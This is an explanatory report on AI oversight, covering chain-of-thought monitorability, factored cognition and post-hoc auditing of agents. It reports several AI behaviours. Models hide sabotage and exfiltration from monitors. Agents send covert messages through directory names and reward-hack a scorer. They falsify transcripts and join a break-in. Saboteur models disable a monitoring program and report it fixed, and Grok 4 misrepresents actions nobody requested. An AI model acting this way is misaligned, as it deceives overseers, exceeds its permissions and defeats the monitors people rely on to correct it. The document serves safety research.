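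Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody asked it to hide anything. Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether they saw only the reasoning or both reasoning and actions. The main cause was that Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when both models reasoned at length, which fits the idea behind the monitorability tax.

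Length did not explain everything. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical justification. Anthropic found the same failure with hints. In a coding test, Astra described a trick for getting around a constraint as ordinary code reorganization, while Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint.

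A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Astra scored as more transparent because it was worse at hiding what it had done, which makes the result less reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as image captions.

OpenAI also told the models to sabotage its services during a coding task, for example by disabling monitoring, and to hide this from the monitors. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the reasoning. The models almost never evaded a specialized monitor that could see everything, but OpenAI had designed that monitor to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority level, which immediately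 alerts the security team.

These sabotage results show what Astra can do when instructed. In ordinary tests, it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent text, so Korbak and colleagues' argument still holds for tasks that require written reasoning. But fewer tasks now require it, because Astra could complete far more tasks than earlier models with its written reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

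Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models. Its reasoning remained legible, though, and the model had no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the same length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview. The developers use different tests, so these results don't support a ranking.

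Assessments from outside the companies have also become more pessimistic. In May, Jordan Taylor of UK AISI gave a personal opinion that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

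One suspected cause is architecture. Press reports describe Astra as a looped model, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping makes reasoning less informative. They gave small models questions with and without a cue, which in some tasks was the correct answer presented as the user's guess. If p₀ is the share of correct answers without the cue and p₁ the share with it, the cue must account for at least

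R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers that follow it. If m is the share of those answers that the monitor attributes to the cue, the score is m / R, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a model gets 40 percent right without the cue and 80 percent with it, so R is 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30 percent of the correct answers to the cue, the score is 0.6.

Wang and colleagues then doubled the number of loops in Ouro-1.4B from four to eight and told it to conceal its use of the cue. The score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic questions, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent on engineering, but stayed fairly stable on five other tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The experiments covered only small models, so they don't show how much looping would matter in a model as capable as Astra.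 OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

Ordinary progress in training may matter more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do better without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity (predicts text more accurately). Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and proposes that all leading developers publish their models' perplexity.

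This is a serious problem for the design choices described above. A developer can choose not to grade the reasoning and not to adopt latent reasoning, but better text prediction is a basic aim of training a language model. Accepting the monitorability tax would help, but it means using a weaker model. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It is also studying monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

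### Training models to be easy to check

Developers could also train for readability directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. They first trained a model with rewards only for correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

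The game adds a verifier, a smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The larger model, called the prover, earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so that it is harder to fool.

After several rounds, the helpful solutions were correct much more often than the original model's, and people could judge them equally well. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. It produced poorly readable solutions when the verifier used a ten-thousandth as much computation as the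 prover, or the same amount. The method needs problems with known answers, and many agent tasks don't have them.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct, to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training for readability. Developers of reasoning models now do something similar when they judge only the final answer during training. But a monitor needs to read the chain of thought, and this approach doesn't train the model to keep it readable.

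Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide that training without using a monitor's verdict, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for a chain of thought is, apart from an adjustment for the answer's length,

log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all the chains).

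The reward is high when a chain of reasoning makes its own answer much more likely than the other chains do, so the text has to carry information about what the model will do. The model could also get a high reward by developing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. A penalty discourages this by limiting how much training can change which answers follow from a given text.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to reason more briefly. On hard science questions, the shorter reasoning had lowered a combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the method recovered 56 percent of that loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. The model's control over its reasoning did not meaningfully change on the science questions once the researchers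 accounted for length.

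## Splitting work into small steps that can be checked

Reading an agent's reasoning may reveal why it made a claim, but checking whether a long piece of work is correct still requires following all of it. Factored cognition is meant to reduce that effort by breaking a large problem into many small subproblems, each of which a person or another model can solve and check separately.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

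The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea in a 2016 essay, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

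Hugh has to answer what he can and split the rest into smaller questions, because if he passed every question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. In an example from the discussion below Christiano's essay, Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that it would follow from three smaller results, A, B and C. He gives each to a copy. The copy working on A splits it again, into Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy that receives Aa knows how to prove it. The copies then pass their proofs back up, each combining only the results it asked for.

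Nobody knows how much such a tree could do. One reader asked about a tree with ten levels in which each person has one day and may ask ten questions, or about 1.1 billion days of work in total. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano also expected safety to conflict with ability, because a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect his interests.

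### Checking one part of an answer

Ought, a nonprofit, worked on practical versions of this idea. In an essay for Ought (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun use the question of whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person. A system could start by clarifying the question and searching for studies. It would then ask the same three things about each study:

- Does it address this question, in people similar to this person?
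- Is it a randomized trial, or an analysis that combines such trials?
- Is its risk of bias acceptably low?

The system discards every study that fails a test and summarizes the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again.

Each small question needs little context. To decide whether a study is a randomized trial, a model needs only the description of that study's methods. A checker can read the same description and compare it with the model's yes or no. If the final advice looks wrong, the checker can trace it to the answer that led to a bad study being included.

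The checker can inspect a random sample of the answers, but may miss a rare mistake that matters. Suppose the search finds 50 studies, so the system gives 150 small answers, and the checker inspects 30 of them at random. If 15 answers are wrong, the checker will find at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. If only one is wrong, the checker will miss it 80 percent of the time, and that one could reverse the advice. Random checks are good for measuring how reliable the steps are on average. To catch a decisive mistake, the checker should concentrate on the few studies that support the conclusion.

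The same approach could expose the false summary in the Project X task, which most of the earlier checks missed. A model could list each claim in the summary with the email that supports it. The claim that the project is two weeks ahead would pass a check against its source, because the attacker's email contains it. It would fail only if another step checked whether the sender works on the project, so whoever splits the task has to think of including that step.

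### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun call this way of working supervision of process. The alternative, supervision of outcomes, rewards a system for good final results and lets it find its own methods. They prefer process partly because some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, give no timely result to learn from. They also expect that a capable system rewarded for measured results will eventually find ways to improve the measurement without doing what people wanted. Their example of trusting a system before seeing its results is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

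*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that a version of this idea is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). An overseer judges each step with its long-term effects in mind, but training doesn't reward the model for what happens later. The model therefore has no incentive to pursue a better final result by taking a step the overseer would reject.

Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together. The parts then stop having separate meanings, so nobody can check them in isolation. In both image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced structured ones. There is some contrary evidence from mathematics, where OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model for scoring solutions was much more reliable when it learned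 from feedback on each step. OpenAI did not know how far this would generalize beyond mathematics.

Rewarding steps conflicts less with the rule against grading a model's reasoning if developers judge only the result that each step passes on.

### Judges who saw only one step

Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only a piece of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, true or not, from smaller claims and short quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

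Each judge saw one step. Some judges saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the smaller ones were true. Other judges saw one smaller claim and its quotes. At least four people judged every step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With arguments split into two layers, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. But the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data. A step passed if nearly the lowest of its judges' estimates was above 23 percent. When they instead used the median estimate and a mark of 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent. The experiment also couldn't show that two layers worked better than one, which matters because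 the case for factored cognition depends on deeper trees handling harder questions.

One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", but this was an insult to immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, but no short quote did. Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In one argument, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad that the political message of a film banned in China was spreading. The smaller claims showed only that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. The expert arguing against the main claim could only quote the review, so they had no way to point out the gap.

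Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections, simplifying individual steps and building larger trees. These changes might fix many of the errors, but simpler steps also leave each judge with less of the review.

### Early experiments with language models

Two studies from 2023 replaced the people with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert et al., 2023) used them to answer questions about scientific papers. A developer began with a trivial division of the task, compared the system's answers with correct ones, and used a visual record of every step to find the one that had failed. The developer then split or rewrote that step and tried again. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts more effectively. The developer, rather than the model, made most of the choices about how to split the work.

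*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer a question. The model could reason in ordinary prose, write and answer smaller questions in one continuous text, or answer each smaller question in a separate context. Using separate contexts produced the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers. Answering smaller questions in one text ranked second on both measures. The study used only one model and four sets of questions, and models have improved greatly since, so the ranking of the methods matters more than the size of the differences.

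### The arithmetic of long tasks

Splitting a task creates many opportunities for error. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then s steps all succeed with probability

p^s.

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. Its chance of completing a million-step task is about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵.

Small steps also make it affordable to repeat each one. Suppose the system asks for answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of the other, and that there are only two possible answers. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins, with n wrong votes and n + k correct ones. Swapping every vote gives an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. The correct answer therefore wins with odds of (p / (1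 − p))^k to 1, or with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.99, each extra vote of required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead k | Chance that a step fails | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Effectively 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

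Requiring a lead of four votes takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, so about four times the computation raises the chance of success from nothing to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on larger pieces works much less well. If one call to the model had to produce 1,000 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being correct, only about one answer in 23,000 would be correct throughout, and the system would have to generate all the others to get enough correct answers for a vote.

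All these figures assume that steps are about equally hard and that errors are independent, meaning a model that gets a step wrong once is no more likely to get it wrong when asked again.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, leading reasoning models that had to produce the whole list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

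Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt.

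The researchers first estimated each model's error rate and price on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95 percent chance of a perfect run. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. The system also threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. It made more than three million calls and solved the puzzle without an error.

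The run also showed that errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers counted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. One move needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model repeatedly read one list backward, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg when the top disk was actually disk 2. It then tried to put disk 13 there. The model wrote the resulting position in two ways, so votes for this one error were split between two candidates, which probably helped the correct answer win.

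Both wrong positions broke the rules of the puzzle, so a few lines of code could have rejected them, just as a policy check rejects an email to the wrong address. A short program can also solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a long task reliably. Voting would be most useful for steps that code can't check, but on those steps it shows only that copies of a model agree.

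### Work that does not split

A difference in how much information each step requires probably explains why the million-move run seems to contradict Radhakrishnan and colleagues' finding that separate contexts made answers less accurate. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next move depends only on the previous move and the current position, whereas the meaning of "brats" in a film review can depend on a sentence several paragraphs away.

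Some knowledge is also hard to pass on in writing. A student who solves a problem in the middle of a mathematics textbook uses habits built up over the earlier exercises. If several people each had 15 minutes to work on the same problem, they would have to put those habits into words before anyone could use them.

Factories and markets show that people can divide a great deal of complicated work. But a project needs all its parts, so one that can't be divided easily can hold up the rest. Finding a good way to divide the work can be the hardest step. MAKER's prompt included the strategy, and *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement as carrying out a known plan.

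Ought answers that splitting a task is also a task, so the system can do it in small steps too. Meyerson and colleagues tried this with multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system got every answer right when multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95 percent right with two six-digit numbers, well above what a single call achieved. But multiplication has a standard method that breaks it into identical small operations, so this result is weak evidence about tasks like writing software or planning a research project.

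General agents are getting better at long, irregular work. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes results on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Every model tested could reliably rebuild small programs, but none could rebuild the largest ones. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored only about 30 percent. If this continues, developers will have less need to split work just so that agents can do it, and the decision to split it will depend more on how much easier that makes the work to check.

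### Errors that every copy shares

Voting makes a step less reliable when the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. Suppose one step in the million has a success rate of 40 percent, and all the wrong votes agree. If an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the correct answer wins that step 16 percent of the time. The chance of completing the whole task then falls from 99 percent to about 16 percent.

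Prompt injection is likely to cause this kind of error. If the attacker's email can make one model report that Project X is ahead of schedule, it can do the same to every copy that reads it. The votes might then be unanimous, and a checker who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the false claim more.

Meyerson and colleagues call shared errors an open problem and suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. Rewording should help with accidental errors, such as when the model read the list backward. It would do little against an injected email, because the email stays the same when the prompt around it changes. Different models might give different answers about the email, but models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. A separate step that checks who sent the email, using data the attacker can't alter, offers better protection than more votes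 on the email's contents.

### Harmless steps and a harmful whole

Limited context can also prevent anyone from noticing what the work is for. Suppose one call writes a polite message from a bank, another designs a login page, and a third sorts a list of customers by age. Each request is ordinary, but together they could set up a fraud against elderly people. The two agents that overspent a shared budget had a similar problem because each purchase was acceptable on its own.

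Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps should make agents safer. Each call sees and affects very little, so people can confine and audit it more easily, and separate calls have less opportunity to cooperate on something harmful. Small models can also do most of the work. The argument is persuasive where one call passes the next only a fixed structure, such as a list of disks. It is weaker where calls exchange free text, as OpenAI's agents did when they left messages for one another from separate containers. Calls to the same model may also behave in the same harmful way without exchanging anything.

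A better answer to the fraud example is to check the whole task as well as its parts. The call that divides the task receives the full request, so a checker can inspect the request and the proposed division before any work begins. A checker can also examine the combined result, but that check may be as large as the one that splitting the work was meant to avoid. Neither check helps if the person committing the fraud splits the task and sends each piece to a different company's model, because then no call receives the full request.

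## The case for general agents audited afterward

Every design described so far limits an agent in ways that someone has to choose in advance. The opposing view is that developers should let a general agent use whatever tools and methods suit the task, then judge it from its records and its behavior in tests. Few people who hold this view would remove all limits. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have built some of the best auditing tools, also run their agents in sandboxes. The disagreement is mostly about where to put the effort, and several arguments favor more auditing.

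### Why generality pays

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act on their own will outcompete "tool AIs", which only give people information to act on. The usual example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Some people hoped advanced AI could work the same way, with a person approving and carrying out every action.

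Part of the argument is economic. If a person's review takes up a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can make the process only 1/h times as fast. If review takes half the time, for example, the process can at most double in speed. The faster the AI becomes, the more its users gain by removing the reviewer. Reviewers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, human players at first improved on the program's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

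The way people use coding agents already fits this argument. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often while it works. They watch the general direction of the work instead of judging each step.

Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps with thinking. An agent can decide which data to collect and how long to work on a problem, while a tool has to make its best guess from what it receives. A short proof is that an agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it does better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

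The proof applies to any restriction, since an email agent with a shell could choose to send one message and do nothing else. But it concerns only the best performance an agent can reach, and the wider choice of actions also includes the ones an attacker wants. The economic argument is strong against human approval but weak against a policy check that takes less than a millisecond. Gwern was predicting what competition will favor, not arguing that auditing afterward is safe, and accepted that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

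In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton makes a historical argument for generality. He argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into AI systems, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play. Statistical methods replaced hand-built knowledge of words and sounds in speech recognition, and neural networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers tend to design for the amount they have now.

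Developers have applied this lesson to agents. Martin (2025) cites Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises adding the structure that current models need and removing it later, before it holds back better ones. Martin also reports that the lesson strongly influenced the lead developer of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) similarly argues that the software around a model, including its tools and guardrails, reflects assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as the model improves.

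Sutton's examples all concern knowledge of how to solve a problem. A fixed workflow contains that kind of knowledge, and so does the hand-written Towers of Hanoi strategy in MAKER's prompt. But a rule that only the manager may receive the Project X summary records what the user wants, which doesn't change as models improve. The lesson therefore counts against rigid plans and hand-designed steps much more than against recipient checks or sandboxes.

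### Problems that nobody thought to forbid

A rule can block only what its author anticipated. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages by encoding them in directory names on a shared software service. A developer could easily forbid agents to email one another and never think of directory names. Someone who reads the agents' records afterward can notice the messages without having predicted them.

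OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review in which OpenAI used its monitors to search the reasoning, actions and outputs its agents had produced in training and evaluations. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

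Two of these behaviors had grown more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to copy the original package and received a high reward. Agents also shared data with one another more often. OpenAI believes this began with training in which agents were supposed to work together. An agent would leave a note as a memory aid, another would find it, and both could then use the same place to communicate.

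These findings showed OpenAI problems that a stronger sandbox would not have fixed. It is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. OpenAI believes its monitors would have caught these agents, which is an argument for monitoring agents while they run. It estimates that the alert would have come more than a day before the break-in, but this may be too optimistic because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior.

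OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

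The investigators found a motive that would have been hard to infer from the agents' actions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not check for this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

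The same belief led agents to falsify their own records. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output read "SPOOFTEST". About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, where they often described these plans openly.

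No team could have read so much text in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, for roughly $400,000. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. It was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by other means, such as trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, but because many transcripts were incomplete, only a little over 90 percent of the activity appeared in them.

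The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations on it. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

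### How an auditing agent works

Models can also look for problems before an incident happens. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three agents that could uncover a model's hidden goals, build safety tests and bring worrying behavior to light. That October, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that has one model audit another. An audit takes five steps:

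1. A researcher describes a situation to test in ordinary language, such as an agent that comes across evidence of wrongdoing in its company's files.
2. One model, the auditor, plans the test, writes instructions for the model under test (the target) and invents tools for it.
3. The target begins its task. The auditor plays the user and makes up the result of each tool call, so the target can "send" an email that goes nowhere.
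4. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
5. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models in 111 situations, and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models also tried to report their fictional employers for apparent wrongdoing. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some reported plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. A recipient check could have blocked those reports, but it would not have revealed how badly the models had misjudged the situation.

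A target may behave better if it realizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the test situations more realistic and added a classifier that reviews each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3 percent, though a model can still suspect a test without saying so. The more realistic situations also hid the opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, so some targets missed them entirely and may have looked safe for that reason.

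The new version also showed that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when asked, and that it did so more than any other model tested.

Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over development of the AI testing tool Petri in May 2026, and Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute have since built Dish, which runs the target model inside real coding-agent software such as Claude Code. The target receives the same instructions and tool definitions as in ordinary use, so the auditor has less to invent and the target has fewer clues that it is being tested.

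Anthropic has also tested whether its audits would catch a dangerous model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. They ran Petri on all five and gave the results to a researcher who didn't know which was which. The researcher identified every model correctly within two hours. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI models for misbehavior. The saboteur changed the program so that it no longer checked for anything, then reported that the problem was fixed.

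Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 10 of 2,000 transcripts receive the maximum score of 1 and the rest average 0.2. The overall average is then 0.204, which looks no different from a harmless model's. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

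The test was unusually hard in one respect, because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than released Claude models do. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Petri alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the test was easy in a more important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to behave well during tests.

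### Models that are harder to mislead

Restrictions prevent less harm if models rarely follow bad instructions. In May 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt each one. Anthropic also reported that Claude Code's auto mode, which automatically approves actions in place of the user, catches about 83 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than it should, before they take effect.

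Someone who uses an agent for a few tasks a day might reasonably accept these odds, but they look worse at scale. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker who sent the same email to a million assistants would take over about a thousand of them. Auto mode lets through about one overeager action in six. Anthropic concludes that defenses of this kind aren't enough on their own, so it also limits what its agents can reach.

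### What the view has to assume

Auditing afterward works as a main safeguard only if reviewers improve as fast as the agents they review. One reason to expect this is that each new model can also serve as an auditor. Auditors can also rerun a test many times and compare thousands of transcripts, while the agent may get only one chance to behave convincingly. But a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and a more capable agent may be better at recognizing tests.

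Reviewers also need records that show what happened. Agents can falsify them, as some did in July, and a sandbox can hide an agent's work from a company's monitoring software. Even an accurate log may not reveal a data leak. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions in a tool's output lead an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful call that the agent was allowed to make.

The view also assumes that people can repair the errors they find late. This is most plausible for errors that an audit finds in testing, because the developer can retrain the model before anyone relies on it. Some damage from real use can also be repaired. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs. A company can replace stolen credentials or restore deleted files. If an audit finds a false claim in the Project X summary, the user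 can send the manager a correction, which may be enough if the manager hasn't yet acted on the claim. But if the agent has forwarded a confidential email to the attacker, the user can find out what was lost but can't get it back.

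## Does review after the fact keep up with agents?

People can repair a mistake after the fact only if they find it in time, and finding it takes more work as agents do more. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor reads every action afterward. It catches 83 percent of the harmful actions, the rate Anthropic reported for auto mode on overeager actions, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

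| Result of one day's monitoring | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1.7 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 |
| Time to review the alarms at two minutes each | About 333 hours |

Reviewing every alarm would take 42 people working eight hours a day, and only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. A team of ten could review 2,400 alarms a day, so the backlog would grow by about 7,600 a day. If they picked alarms at random, they would find about two of the ten harmful actions.

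False alarms cause nearly all of this work. If N actions include h harmful ones, and the monitor flags a share c of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

hc / (hc + f(N − h)).

For one alarm in ten to be real, the false alarm rate f would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.0075 percent, or one false alarm in 13,000 harmless actions. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful actions. A policy check on an email's recipient blocks a wrong address automatically, so it adds no alarms for people to review.

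### How carefully people review

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, but that doesn't prove they were careless. Most requests are probably harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. A better measure of carelessness would be how often users approve harmful requests.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, which may be a sensible way to use limited attention. But Anthropic points out that this works only if users notice when the agent goes off course, which becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

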